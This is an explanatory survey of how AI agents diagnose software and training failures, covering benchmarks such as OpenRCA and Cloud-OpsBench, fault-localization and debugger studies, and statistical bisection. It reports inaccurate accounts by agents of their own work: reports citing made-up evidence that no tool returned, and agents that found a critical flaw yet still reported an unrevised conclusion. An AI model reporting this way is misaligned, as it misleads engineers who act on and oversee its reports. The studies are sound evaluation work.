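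Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* argues that some of these questions can't be answered from the data. In one case, the labelled cause is high memory use in a database, but memory use is about 98% before, during and after the supposed start of the fault, so the data don't show when it began. In another, 13 components behave unusually, and the one labelled as the cause shows fewer anomalies than many of the others. The data also lack records of releases and configuration changes, which solved the invented incident above.

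Xu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by having three experienced engineers check 412 failures against the telemetry. The engineers removed those whose cause they could not identify or whose label did not match the data, leaving the 335. The three examples suggest that this screening missed some cases, but they don't show how common the problem is, and Traversal has the same commercial interest here as in ORCA-bench.

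Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate failures caused by bad reasoning from those caused by bad data. They gave a second agent the correct answer to each failed case and had it search for a chain of evidence supporting that answer. If it found one, they attributed the failure to a gap in reasoning, and otherwise to ambiguous data. This method undercounts the ambiguous cases, as they acknowledge, because someone who knows the answer can often build an explanation that the evidence alone would not have singled out.

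They then turned the results into written rules about which patterns in the metrics indicate which fault. Rules drawn from one installation of the online market raised the share of fully correct answers on a second installation from 14.1% to 35.9%. Rules written from only the names of the faults and metrics raised it to 19.2%. Much of what the model lacked, then, was knowledge of how faults look in that particular system. General advice on how to proceed helped it less. When Gopal and Krishnan removed a five-step procedure from the prompt, the model solved 22 cases instead of 11, though that difference could be chance. One of the steps was to favour the earliest anomaly.

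Later benchmarks changed the task from prediction to interactive investigation. The agent has to decide what to look at next, rather than work from data someone else has chosen, and its conclusion should rest on what it found. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a ticket-booking system whose database has stopped accepting changes. In the prediction version, the model receives logs that include the database's write errors. In the interactive version, it is told only that payments are failing. It has to ask which services the payment service depends on, pick the order service from the list and request that service's logs.

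Cloud-OpsBench contains 754 such cases from an online shop with 11 services and the ticket-booking system with 41. Wang and colleagues caused each fault in a real Kubernetes installation, confirmed that it produced the intended symptom, and stored the system's responses to hundreds of possible queries. Agents choose their own queries and receive the stored responses. Wang and colleagues kept a case only if the agent's tools could reveal every fact the diagnosis requires.

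Clark and colleagues argue that a snapshot of stored responses reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs, because an agent can't probe the system and see how it reacts. Wang and colleagues reply that the same fault can vary in severity between live runs, so two agents may not face the same problem. Snapshots are therefore better for comparing agents, while a noisy live system is better practice for real work.

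Cloud-OpsBench also scores the evidence. For each case, annotators list the facts that a complete investigation must establish. Take a Kubernetes service that receives no traffic because it looks for programs with the wrong label. The agent must see that the service has no programs to send requests to (M₁). It must also see which labels the service looks for (M₂) and which labels the programs actually carry (M₃), or find both in one configuration file (M₄). The requirement is

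M₁ ∧ [M₄ ∨ (M₂ ∧ M₃)],

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". For partial credit, an "and" takes the average of its parts and an "or" takes the best of them. An agent that establishes M₁ and M₂ but never looks at the programs' labels gets (1 + ½)/2, or 0.75. Its evidence is incomplete even if its diagnosis is right.

Agents often give the right answer without complete evidence. GPT-5 named the correct component and type of fault in 68% of cases on both the shop and the ticket system. It did so without complete evidence in 33.1% of all cases on the shop and 29.4% on the ticket system, nearly half of its correct answers. The agents had a list of possible answers, as in OpenRCA, which makes a lucky guess easier than it would be in a real incident.

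Wang and colleagues read 100 of these incomplete investigations, which came from three models, to check whether the scoring was too strict. In 73 of them, the agent had stopped at an informative error message without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed between causes that the evidence could not distinguish. Only 5 had established the cause by a valid route that the annotators had not listed. *DataTrace* (2026), which applies similar scoring to faults in data systems, notes that OpenRCA's 2026 successor also found that many correct answers lacked adequate support.

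GPT-5 is well over a year old, but results depend on the harness as well as the model. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in different harnesses with the same limit of 50 diagnostic calls. Their comparison is also a fairer test of whether longer investigations help.

| GLM-5.1 on the ticket system | Diagnostic calls per case | Correct diagnosis | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 10.2 | 55% | 38% |
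| Codex | 16.9 | 67% | 81% |
| OpenCode | 22.0 | 63% | 71% |

With either coding harness, the model investigated further and got more cases right, but the longest investigations were not the best. Extra calls help only if they supply a missing fact. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, averaged almost 16 steps on the shop, but 45% of its calls exactly repeated earlier ones, and it collected all the required evidence in only 19% of cases.

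### Recurrent reasoning failures

Riddell and colleagues sorted the mistakes into 16 types. They had GPT-5 label 3,073 records of investigations, and two researchers checked a sample of 30. According to their summary, the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the most common failures were made-up evidence and claims that the evidence was too weak to support. Four others were most clearly associated with wrong diagnoses: settling on one hypothesis too early, going in circles, picking evidence arbitrarily and keeping a belief that later results contradict. Hard incidents may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer, so these associations don't show how much preventing the failures would improve accuracy.

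Wang and colleagues add mistakes in tool use. For example, an agent may test a connection on the wrong port, get a real connection error, and treat it as a symptom of the incident, although its own test caused the error.

A reader can catch many of these mistakes with the agent's report and the log of its tool calls.

| Failure | What happens | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up evidence | The report cites a log line or number that no tool returned | Search the log of tool calls for it |
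| Blaming the messenger | The agent blames the service that reported the error | See whether it inspected the services that this one depends on |
| Fixing on one hypothesis | The agent stops at the first plausible cause | Look for a rival explanation and the result that ruled it out |
| Ignoring contrary results | A claim survives evidence against it | Read the results that arrived after the claim first appeared |
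| Wrong order in time | The supposed cause begins after the symptom | Write the two start times side by side |
| Unjustified precision | The agent blames one copy of a service without evidence that sets it apart | Look for the same measurement from the other copies |
| Misread silence | The agent treats a missing log or program as no evidence | List the components on the failing path for which the report gives no data |
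| Misdirected query | The agent checks the wrong port, service or time | Compare the inputs of the call with the configuration |
| Going in circles | The agent repeats calls without learning anything new | Count identical calls |

Stronger models still make some of these mistakes. The agents in SREGym that pursued the first anomaly they saw ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gopal and Krishnan cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, who ran five models on all of OpenRCA and found twelve types of mistake. Both weaker and stronger models made the most frequent ones, and better prompts alone did not remove them.

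An agent may also search only the part of the system it knows best. In one SREGym problem, a disk intermittently fails to return data. Stratus and Claude Code each tried the problem three times and blamed the application's error handling every time. Neither agent proposed checking the disk in any run. A reader can catch this by checking whether the agent's report covers the application, Kubernetes, the operating system and the hardware, because the agent has not ruled out any layer it didn't examine.

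### Checking that a diagnosis rests on observations

An agent can give a correct answer or make a successful repair without having made the observations needed to support it. When agents in SREGym misdiagnosed the problem, they still restored the service in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. In some of these runs, they corrected themselves along the way. In others, they applied a familiar remedy for the symptom without understanding the cause, so the problem may return.

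Wang and colleagues describe three investigations in which the diagnosis was right but an essential fact was missing.

| Diagnosis | What the agent observed | What it never checked |
|---|---|---|
| A service looks for programs with the wrong label | The service looks for `shipping_service` and finds no programs | The programs' actual label, `shippingservice` |
| A login service uses the wrong database port | Connections to port 34001 fail | The port the database service actually offers, 3306 |
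| A delay in the code slows the product catalogue | Slow requests went from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, with no relevant errors in the log | The code, which contains a three-second pause |

All three reports would sound convincing, but a connection to port 34001 would also fail if the port were right and the database were down. An engineer who trusted that report might change a correct setting. In each case, one or two more read-only queries would have shown whether the report was right.

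The following procedure finds such gaps. It requires the log of tool calls as well as the report.

1. Split the diagnosis into separate claims: what failed, when it started, which component caused it, how the fault works and how it led to the symptom. Include each claim that something is not the cause.
2. Next to each claim, write down the tool call and the part of its result that supports it. The agent's own summary of a result doesn't count.
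3. Check that the call covered the right component and the right period.
4. If the claim is that two things don't match, find an observation of each. If it concerns a setting or a line of code, find the place where the agent read it.
5. Ask whether another cause would have produced the same observations. If so, look for one that tells them apart.
6. Mark each claim without support as a hypothesis, and send the agent back for the missing observation before anyone acts on it.

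In the invented shop incident, the claim that the policy blocks the payment service requires two entries in the second step: the text of the policy and the payment service's label. The claim that the currency service has not crashed requires the service's Kubernetes status, because a crashed service could also have an empty log.

The fifth step matters even when an observation supports every claim. On Cloud-OpsBench's online shop, the small model Qwen3-14B collected all the required evidence but still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of cases. In those cases, its log of tool calls would have contained all the evidence a reader needed to find the right diagnosis.

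## Finding the fault in the code

Telemetry can lead an investigator to a service, a setting or a release. If the cause is a mistake in the program, someone still has to find the line or function that contains it, a step called fault localization. To do this, an agent can read the source code, run the program on inputs it chooses, or step through it in a debugger, which pauses a running program and shows the values of its variables.

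By late 2026, agents could find nearly every fault in a short program just by reading it. In large codebases they usually reach the right file, but the evidence that they find the right lines is weaker.

### One fault, found three ways

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted the fault in this function, shown here with clearer variable names. The function should return the best profit from buying a share once and selling it later. Infinity, written `inf`, stands for the lowest price until the program reads a price.

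```python
1  def max_profit(prices):
2      best, lowest = 0, inf
3      for price in prices:
4          best = max(best, price + lowest)
5          lowest = min(lowest, price)
6      return best
```

An agent that reads the code compares each line with the description. Profit is the selling price minus the buying price, but line 4 adds them. The agent can give its answer in a single response, but it needs to know what the function is for, because addition is valid Python.

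The agent tests the function by running it on an input whose answer it can work out independently. With prices of 7, 1, 5, 3, 6 and 4, the best plan is to buy at 1 and sell at 6, so the function should return 5, but it returns infinity. Only `lowest` starts as infinity, and only line 4 combines `lowest` with `best`, so the agent suspects line 4. A short script produces this evidence, but the agent still has to read the code to trace the result to a line.

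To step through the function, the agent sets a breakpoint at line 4, which makes the program pause there. At the first pause, `price` is 7, `lowest` is infinity and `best` is 0, all of which are correct. After the agent executes line 4, `best` is infinity, which is wrong, so the fault is in that line. The agent had to start the debugger, set the breakpoint, run to it, inspect the values, step and inspect them again. An agent that sends these commands one at a time needs a new response from the model for each.

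### The October 2026 experiment

Daxerer and colleagues measured how much an agent gains from running and stepping through short Python programs. They took 150 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, each with a description, a correct solution and a set of tests. They then made up to five faulty versions of each solution by changing one expression on one line. Each change introduced a number off by one, a wrong arithmetic operator, a wrong comparison or logical operator, a wrong variable, or a constant in place of the returned value. After discarding faults that no test caught and programs that failed their other checks, they had 610 faults in 144 programs. The median correct program was 8 lines long for easy exercises, 11 for medium ones and 19 for hard ones.

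The models may have seen these public exercises in training, and an agent that remembers the correct solution can find the fault by comparison. Daxerer and colleagues therefore also rewrote the programs with five recipes that change the code but not what it does:

- Rename the variables to single letters.
- Write numbers in roundabout ways, such as 7 − 7 for 0, and split statements into several lines.
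- Rebuild the loops and wrap conditions in double negations.
- Add code that has no effect, conditions that are always true, and irrelevant comments.
- Combine many of these changes.

They kept a rewritten program only if its correct version passed every test, its faulty version failed in the same way as before, and undoing the fault made the tests pass. That left 3,022 rewritten programs.

The experiment covered three models: OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Each agent received the description and the code with numbered lines, but not the tests, and had to name the faulty line. In the first setting, it had no tools. In the second, it could run its own scripts and use a debugger. In the third, it had the same tools and was told to use them to gather evidence before deciding. Each model tried each of the 3,632 programs twice in each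 setting, for a total of 65,376 runs.

| Rewritten programs | No tools | Optional tools | Encouraged tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6, faults found | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8, faults found | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1, faults found | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Luna 6, tokens per run | 2,000 | 3,300 | 55,000 |
| Qwen 3.8, tokens per run | 5,000 | 38,300 | 73,500 |
| Sol 6.1, tokens per run | 1,700 | 4,900 | 32,200 |

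Without tools, the agents found between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults in the original programs, so rewriting the programs made little difference. Neither renaming the variables nor using the recipe that made the median program five times as long lowered accuracy much. Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 lost more, between 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points, on the two recipes that rebuilt loops and used double negations. In about 70% of their new errors, they identified a doubly negated condition as the fault, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. The agents were looking for one fault in each program, and a double negation looks like one. Running the program shows that the condition works as intended.

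On the rewritten programs, encouraging tool use removed 63% of Luna 6's remaining errors and 61% of Qwen 3.8's. This took 14.7 to 27 times as many tokens as reading alone, depending on the model. Sol 6.1 used 18 times as many tokens with no benefit, because it had almost no errors left to remove.

When the tools were optional, the agents used the debugger in only 0.2% to 6.2% of runs on the rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran a script instead. Luna 6 used no tool in 88% of its runs, yet its accuracy rose by 1.5 points. In a later breakdown by Daxerer and colleagues, about half of that gain came from runs without tool calls, so running the program can't explain all of it. The experiment also had no setting in which agents could run programs but not step through them. It shows that agents got most of the benefit without stepping, but not how much each tool contributed.

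The way Daxerer and colleagues graded the answers also affects the results. A recipe might split line 4 of the example like this:

```python
total = price + lowest
larger = max(best, total)
best = larger
```

The mistake is in the first of these lines, but an answer naming any of the three counted as correct. Accepting only the exact line would have lowered Luna 6's score without tools from 96.7% to 89.4%. The more generous rule seems fair because, of 135 checked answers that named a neighbouring line, 133 explained the planted fault correctly.

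### What the extra accuracy costs

The table below applies these rates to 1,000 faults in rewritten programs. The times assume that the runs take place one after another.

| Model and setting | Faults found | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6, no tools | 967 | $0.32 | 2.1 hours |
| Luna 6, optional tools | 982 | $0.38 | 1.8 hours |
| Luna 6, encouraged tools | 988 | $1.60 | 13.1 hours |
| Sol 6.1, no tools | 999 | $3.41 | 1.4 hours |

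When Luna 6 is given tools and encouraged to use them, it finds 21 more faults than it does without tools, for an extra $1.28, or about 6 cents each. When it is offered the tools without that encouragement, it finds 15 more faults than without tools, for an extra 6 cents in total. The encouragement therefore adds only 6 faults for another $1.22, or about 20 cents each. Given the uncertainty in the accuracy figures, that last gain could be anywhere between 2 and 10 faults.

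Twenty cents is a good price if an engineer would otherwise have to look for the fault, since 12 seconds of work at $60 an hour costs the same. The delay may matter more, because the average run takes 47 seconds with the instruction and 6 without it. Switching to Sol 6.1 without tools is better value than adding the instruction. It finds 17 more faults than Luna 6 with optional tools, at about 18 cents each, and answers in 5 seconds.

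Another option is to start with the cheapest setting and switch to a more expensive one only when the resulting fix fails its tests. This works only if the tests would expose a wrong fix. The savings could matter much more in a large codebase, where one repair attempt can cost over a dollar instead of a fraction of a cent.

### From single steps to summaries

Earlier models had more to gain from seeing a program run, because they were worse at working out what code does by reading it. Daxerer and colleagues cite results on CRUXEval, a test that asks what a short Python function returns. Earlier models got 46% to 81% of answers right, and recent ones get 93% to 98%. But earlier models were also bad at using debuggers.

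*debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that could use pdb, Python's built-in debugger, with agents that could only view files, edit them and run the tests. On 133 short exercises, access to pdb lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 76.4% to 69.7%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the agents issued debugger commands without a clear strategy. They also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems reported in open-source Python projects.

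| Problems solved on SWE-bench Lite | No debugger | pdb from the start | pdb after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |

GPT-4o's drop here is small enough to be chance, while the other three models clearly improved. But their gains may not come from stepping through the program, because pdb also gave them an easier way to run their own code. Without pdb, an agent could see a variable's value only by editing the program to print it, and it was limited to ten edits.

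Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *InspectCoder*, found a much larger loss. They had Qwen2.5-Max try to repair 607 faulty programs it had written. With direct access to pdb, it repaired 25.7% of them, compared with 58.9% when a model imagined the debugger's output instead. The agent often sent commands that made no sense at that point, such as setting a breakpoint after the program had crashed, and this corrupted the session. Long debugger output also confused it. InspectCoder puts a layer of software between the agent and pdb that keeps track of the session, rejects invalid commands and shortens the output. With this layer, the model repaired 67.9% of the programs.

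InspectCoder also lets an agent change a value while the program is paused. In one session, a program crashed while converting text to numbers. The agent paused it just before the crash and found that the values were inside an extra layer of brackets. It removed that layer in memory and resumed the program, which finished without an error. The agent tested its explanation without editing the file, so it would have had nothing to undo if the explanation had been wrong. Zeller did much the same when he set the size to 2 by hand in his sorting example.

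A debugger built for people shows one step at a time. This suits a person, who can glance at each step, but an agent needs a full response from the model to take one. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, therefore built an interface that summarises a whole function call at once. For `max_profit`, the summary would look roughly like this:

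```text
max_profit(prices=[7, 1, 5, 3, 6, 4])
line 2   best = 0, lowest = inf
line 3   price = 7
line 4   best changes from 0 to inf
line 5   lowest changes from inf to 7
         (4 passes through the loop skipped)
line 3   price = 4
line 4   no change
line 5   no change
returns  inf
```

The agent sees in one result what previously took several debugger commands. The interface shows only the first and last passes through a long loop, so the agent needs a separate query to see a value that goes wrong halfway through. The agent can also view a tree of function calls, move between a function and its caller, go back to an earlier call, or run a statement at a chosen point. The interface reruns the program to collect the details, about five times per task on average. The interface is less suited to faults that depend on the timing of parallel processes.

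Xiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fault in Astropy, a library for astronomers. One of its functions reports which outputs of a model depend on which inputs, and it gave a wrong answer for nested models without an error message. An agent with no debugger changed the code, got the same wrong answer and tried another change. An agent with pdb sent 29 commands without clear progress. The summary of a helper function shows the fault. The function receives a correct table of values, but one line fills part of the result with ones instead of copying those values.

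They also compared the approaches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems of the same type. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent without a debugger solved 55.0% at an average cost of $1.02. With pdb it solved 55.8% at $1.62, and with the new interface 63.8% at $1.28. The agent tried pdb on 191 problems and abandoned the attempt in 53% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, so current models may gain less from the summaries. But in the same experiment, stronger models chose to use the interface more often than weaker ones.

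### How far the result carries to large codebases

The agents in the October experiment could see the whole program at once, had a full description of what it should do, and knew that it contained exactly one fault. Investigators of real systems rarely have all these advantages. An agent that knows there is one fault can pick the most suspicious line and never has to conclude that the code is fine. The experiment therefore can't show how often an agent would blame correct code when the real cause is a bad setting or a broken disk. Daxerer and colleagues say their findings do not directly apply to projects with many files, incomplete descriptions, or faults that span several statements.

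A repository, the full collection of a project's files, can run to millions of tokens, so an agent has to choose what to read. *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents spent 48% of their turns finding the fault before they wrote their first fix.

Agents are good at finding the right file. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified and on 854 faults in Java programs. Without help, the agents opened a file that the developers' fix had changed in 88.6% to 99.4% of runs, usually within the first few steps. In most of a sample of 40 runs, the agent began by searching for names from the problem report or the failing test. In 13 of the 40, it revised its judgement of where the fault was after reading further.

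Opening the right file is much easier than naming the faulty line, as the different measures show.

| Study | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daxerer and colleagues | Name the faulty statement in a short rewritten program, without tools | 96.7% to 99.9% |
| Shi and colleagues | Open a file that the developers' fix changed | 88.6% to 99.4% |
| Tamoyan and colleagues | Name such a file as the first choice | 84% |
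| Tamoyan and colleagues | Cover the lines that the developers' fix changed | 39% |

The last two results come from running SHERLOC, a system that searches a repository and reports likely locations and causes, on SWE-bench Lite. Those runs used an older model than the other two studies, so codebase size alone doesn't explain the gap. Familiarity with these public projects could have inflated the file results, but when Tamoyan and colleagues hid the file paths in the reports on SWE-bench Verified, the score fell by only about one point.

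The system also did better than the line result suggests, because a real fault often has no single correct location. In SWE-bench Verified, a fifth of the developers' fixes only add lines, so there is no existing faulty line to find. Shi and colleagues compared successful repairs of the same problem and found that they changed different lines in 39% of cases. But in the October experiment, each fault was on one known line because the researchers had put it there.

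Agents find files so well by themselves that extra tools for locating faults add little. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) improved repair success by 12.8% by giving better locations to Agentless, which locates and repairs faults in a fixed sequence. But when Shi and colleagues gave the output of six location tools to agents that could also search for themselves, the agents solved slightly fewer problems in 17 of 18 comparisons and 0.4 percentage points more in the other. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The tools shortened the search, but in 13 of the 18 comparisons they used more tokens than they saved.

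Shi and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6 Luna correct information taken from the developers' fixes. They did this with the original SWE-bench Verified reports, with versions that left out clues to the fault's location, and with 221 larger repairs that changed almost four files on average.

| Problems solved by GPT-5.6 Luna | Original reports | Reports without location clues | Larger repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
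| No extra information | 73.4% | 68.4% | 50.2% |
| Correct functions or classes | 76.2% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| Cause of the fault | 77.8% | 75.4% | 52.9% |
| Both | 80.0% | 81.4% | 52.9% |

In the first two columns, providing the cause helped more than providing the location. It may have helped partly by hinting at the fix, because the model that described the causes had been given the fix, although it was told to leave it out. SHERLOC's reports also explain the suspected cause, and they raised the success rate of repair agents by 4.4 points on average. On the larger repairs, GPT-5.6 Luna failed almost half the time even when it was given both the location and the cause. Most of the remaining difficulty there is in writing a complete fix.

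Wrong locations can hurt an agent more than right ones help it. When a tool called OrcaLoca listed only wrong locations, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 60.4% to 48.1%. Agents usually started with the files they were given, even when all of them were wrong. Many recovered by following function calls or finding evidence against the suggestion. But on the Java programs, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached a correct file in fewer than half of the cases where every suggested file was wrong. Someone who suspects a particular file should tell the agent why and make clear that it is only a suspicion.

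## Running experiments to test a suspected cause

An agent can identify suspected causes of a failure by reading code and telemetry. To find out whether one of them is the actual cause, the agent has to change it and see whether the failure changes too. If a program gives the same result every time, one run before the change and one after may be enough. Machine-learning systems are harder to test, because two training runs of the same code get different scores, each run can take hours, and one fault can hide another.

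### What makes a test sound

In the invented training case, the engineer suspected the new learning-rate schedule and tested it. A written plan for that test might have looked like this.

| Part of the plan | In the invented case |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new schedule lowered the arithmetic score |
| Change | Restore the old schedule and nothing else |
| Comparison | This week's code on the same documents, which averages 64% |
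| Repetition | Four runs |
| Check that the change took effect | Read the learning rate that the run records at several steps |
| Result that refutes the hypothesis | An average closer to 64% than to the old code's 70% |

If she had restored the old loader along with the schedule, the score would have recovered and she would have blamed the schedule. The runs being compared have to match in everything except the suspected cause, so she did not rely on last week's score, which came from a run on last week's documents.

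Repeating an experiment reduces the chance of being misled by luck. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a single run of the faulty code reaches 67% about one time in six, but the average of four runs gets that high only about one time in 44.

People often skip checking that their change took effect. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in an April 2026 note about a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called `window_size`, and human contestants missed this for months until an agent system called Station found it. Anyone who changed the setting to test it would have seen no difference and might have wrongly ruled it out as a cause.

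The engineer should write down what result would refute the hypothesis before the runs finish. Otherwise, she could interpret an average of 66% as a partial recovery if she liked the hypothesis, or as noise if she didn't.

Language models tend to test cases that fit their own guess. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models play a game from psychology. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, and learns whether each one fits. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers", the first triple is 2, 4, 6, and the player guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Testing 8, 10, 12 can't show that the guess is wrong because it fits both rules, but testing 1, 2, 3 can because it fits only the hidden rule.

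Prompts that encouraged the models to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned before answering. The strongest of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73% to 78%, and current models may gain even less. A test is useful if it would probably fail when the hypothesis is false. Useful tests can include those that the hypothesis predicts will succeed, such as the schedule test, which refuted the hypothesis when the score did not recover.

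*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method in which the model, before making a proposed change, writes what the change should achieve and then lists concrete ways that prediction could fail. It can run checks only after it has finished the list. A model that raises doubts and tests them in the same loop tends to raise only those that seem easy to resolve.

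A written condition does not help if no result could meet it, or if the agent ignores the result. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 800 attempts by agents at research tasks from seven scientific fields. The agents ran on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Failure | Share of the 800 attempts |
|---|---|
| The experiment did not test the stated hypothesis | 52.5% |
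| The condition for disproof was out of reach | 44.6% |
| The method did not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The agent found a critical flaw and still reported the unrevised conclusion | 82.5% |

Another agent labelled the attempts, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 50, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the category that includes the last row. Most of the tasks were open-ended, with nothing in the environment to show whether the agent was making progress. Debugging usually provides such a signal, because the symptom either goes away or stays. Fei and colleagues suggest a remedy for the last failure that would also work in debugging. If the agent writes that its own result is uninterpretable, the harness can reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim.

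### Finding one change among 64

The engineer had 64 suspect changes. Bisection starts with a version known to be good and a later one known to be bad. She would train the version halfway between them, decide whether it is good or bad, and keep the half that must contain the harmful change. Since 2⁶ = 64, repeating this for six steps in total would leave one change.

Each decision can be wrong, because the scores vary. Suppose good versions average 71%, bad ones average 64%, and she calls a version bad if it scores below the midpoint, 67.5%. The midpoint is 3.5 points, or 1.17 standard deviations, from either average, so a single run lands on the wrong side about 12% of the time. The chance that all six decisions are right is 0.88⁶, or about 46%, so she would probably blame the wrong change.

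Averaging several runs at each step reduces the error. If *a* and *b* are the good and bad averages, σ is the standard deviation of a single run, and *n* is the number of runs per step, then

error per step = Φ(−(*a* − *b*)√*n* / 2σ)

chance that all *k* steps are right = (1 − error per step)ᵏ

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Averaging four runs halves the standard deviation to 1.5 points, which cuts the error rate to about 1% per step and raises the chance of finding the right change to about 94%.

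| Runs per step | Total runs | Error per step, 71% against 64% | All six steps right, 71% against 64% | All six steps right, 70% against 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12% | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 12 | 5% | 74% | 61% |
| 4 | 24 | 1% | 94% | 87% |
| 8 | 48 | 0.05% | 99.7% | 99% |

The last column is there because the old code averaged 70% over the engineer's four runs, while the 71% that started the investigation came from a single run. People investigate gaps that look large, so the first gap they see tends to overstate the real one. The repeated measurement is a safer basis for planning the search.

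One wrong decision leads the search to the wrong change, even if every later decision is right. Suppose change 20 caused the problem, but version 32 gets a lucky score and passes as good. The search moves on to changes 33 to 64, where every version is bad. The next five tests correctly come out bad, and the search ends at change 33. Training version 32 again would expose the mistake, because version 32 should be good if change 33 is the cause.

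*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google uses this check when it searches for the change that broke a test. Because some tests fail at random, Google verifies an answer by rerunning the test many times on the blamed version and on the one before it. The answer is wrong if the test ever passes on the blamed version or never passes on the version before it. Google also checks that a pass came before a failure and a failure before a pass, in case the result depends on the time of day or something else outside the code. The engineer could do the same by alternating between good and bad versions.

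About 40% of the 13,600 test breakages in Google's evaluation had no culprit, because the test had failed by chance. Anyone who bisects such a failure will end up blaming a change that didn't cause it, so the engineer was right to confirm the drop first. Where there was a culprit, ordinary bisection found it about 96.1% of the time, and a method that tracks probabilities found it 97.5% of the time. Its advantage was much larger where there was no culprit. These figures don't apply directly to training scores, because Henderson and colleagues assume that a broken test never passes by chance, whereas a faulty training run can easily get a good score.

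*Git Bayesect* (hauntsaninja, 2026) applies a similar method to results that can be wrong in both directions, such as those from a machine-learning system whose pass rate on an evaluation has fallen from 95% to 75%. The tool gives each change a probability of being the culprit and updates all of them after every run. Suppose there are four candidates at 25% each, and a test fails 80% of the time after the harmful change and 20% of the time before it. If the test fails on the second-oldest version, the two oldest candidates rise to 40% each and the two newest fall to 10% each. Ordinary bisection would have permanently discarded the two newest.

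The same approach would save the engineer some runs. If she tests the halfway version first and it scores 62%, there is a 99% probability that it is bad, and she can move on. If it scores 67%, the probability is only 60%, and she should run it again. A fixed cutoff treats the two scores alike. She could also give the data-loader change a higher starting probability, because the wrong answers involved large numbers. The tool assumes that only one change caused the shift, so it could mislead her if two changes did.

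Bisection can save a lot of measurement even when each step needs many runs. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) looks for changes that made programs use more energy and runs each version's tests 30 times. Bisection measured 230 versions, compared with 1,932 when every version was measured. But bisection can miss an increase in energy use if a later change reverses it, because the versions at the two ends of the range then have similar energy use.

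An agent can also bisect by reading code, without running tests. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026), the agent reads the code at each halfway point and judges whether the bug is already there. When 33 or fewer candidates remain, it compares them directly. However, the agent starts with the finished fix, which shows what the bug looks like. The engineer had no fix yet and would still have needed an experiment to confirm a judgement made from reading.

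### What cheaper runs risk

Twenty-four full training runs may cost too much, so an investigator will want to train a smaller model or stop early. The danger is that a cheaper run may also show a smaller difference between good and bad versions. If that difference halves, each step needs four times as many runs. For an error of about 1% per step, the number of runs needed is roughly

*n* = (4.65σ / (*a* − *b*))²

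With a gap of 7 points and a standard deviation of 3, this gives four runs per step. Suppose a run a quarter as long uses a quarter of the compute but shows a gap of only 2 points, with the same standard deviation. Each step then needs 49 short runs, which use as much compute as about 12 full ones, so the whole search would use about three times as much compute as it would with full runs.

Short or small-scale runs can also miss a fault that appears only late in training or in a large model. An investigator should therefore first run the known good and known bad versions at the reduced scale. If the fault doesn't appear there, runs at that scale can't be used to search for its cause.

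Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, compared short and full runs for AutoExperiment, a benchmark in which agents write missing code for machine-learning experiments and run it. They had shortened some experiments to save time, for instance by training for fewer steps, and they judged 92 solutions by both versions. Of the solutions that passed the short version, 95.9% also passed the full one, and of those that passed the full version, 94.9% also passed the short one. That is good enough for telling working code from broken code, but it doesn't show that short runs can detect a drop of a few points.

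The best quick test often measures something closer to the suspected cause. The engineer, for example, compared the number of documents the two loaders delivered. That number did not vary by chance, so one run of each loader was enough.

### Bench the Weights

*Bench the Weights*, published in November 2026, shows where changing one thing at a time, good advice so far, can fail. Faro and colleagues took 42 public neural networks for tasks such as processing language, recognising images and transcribing speech. Each had between 1 million and 230 million weights, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. A bug-planting agent altered up to 3% of the weights in each network, creating two or three bugs that another agent could reverse exactly.

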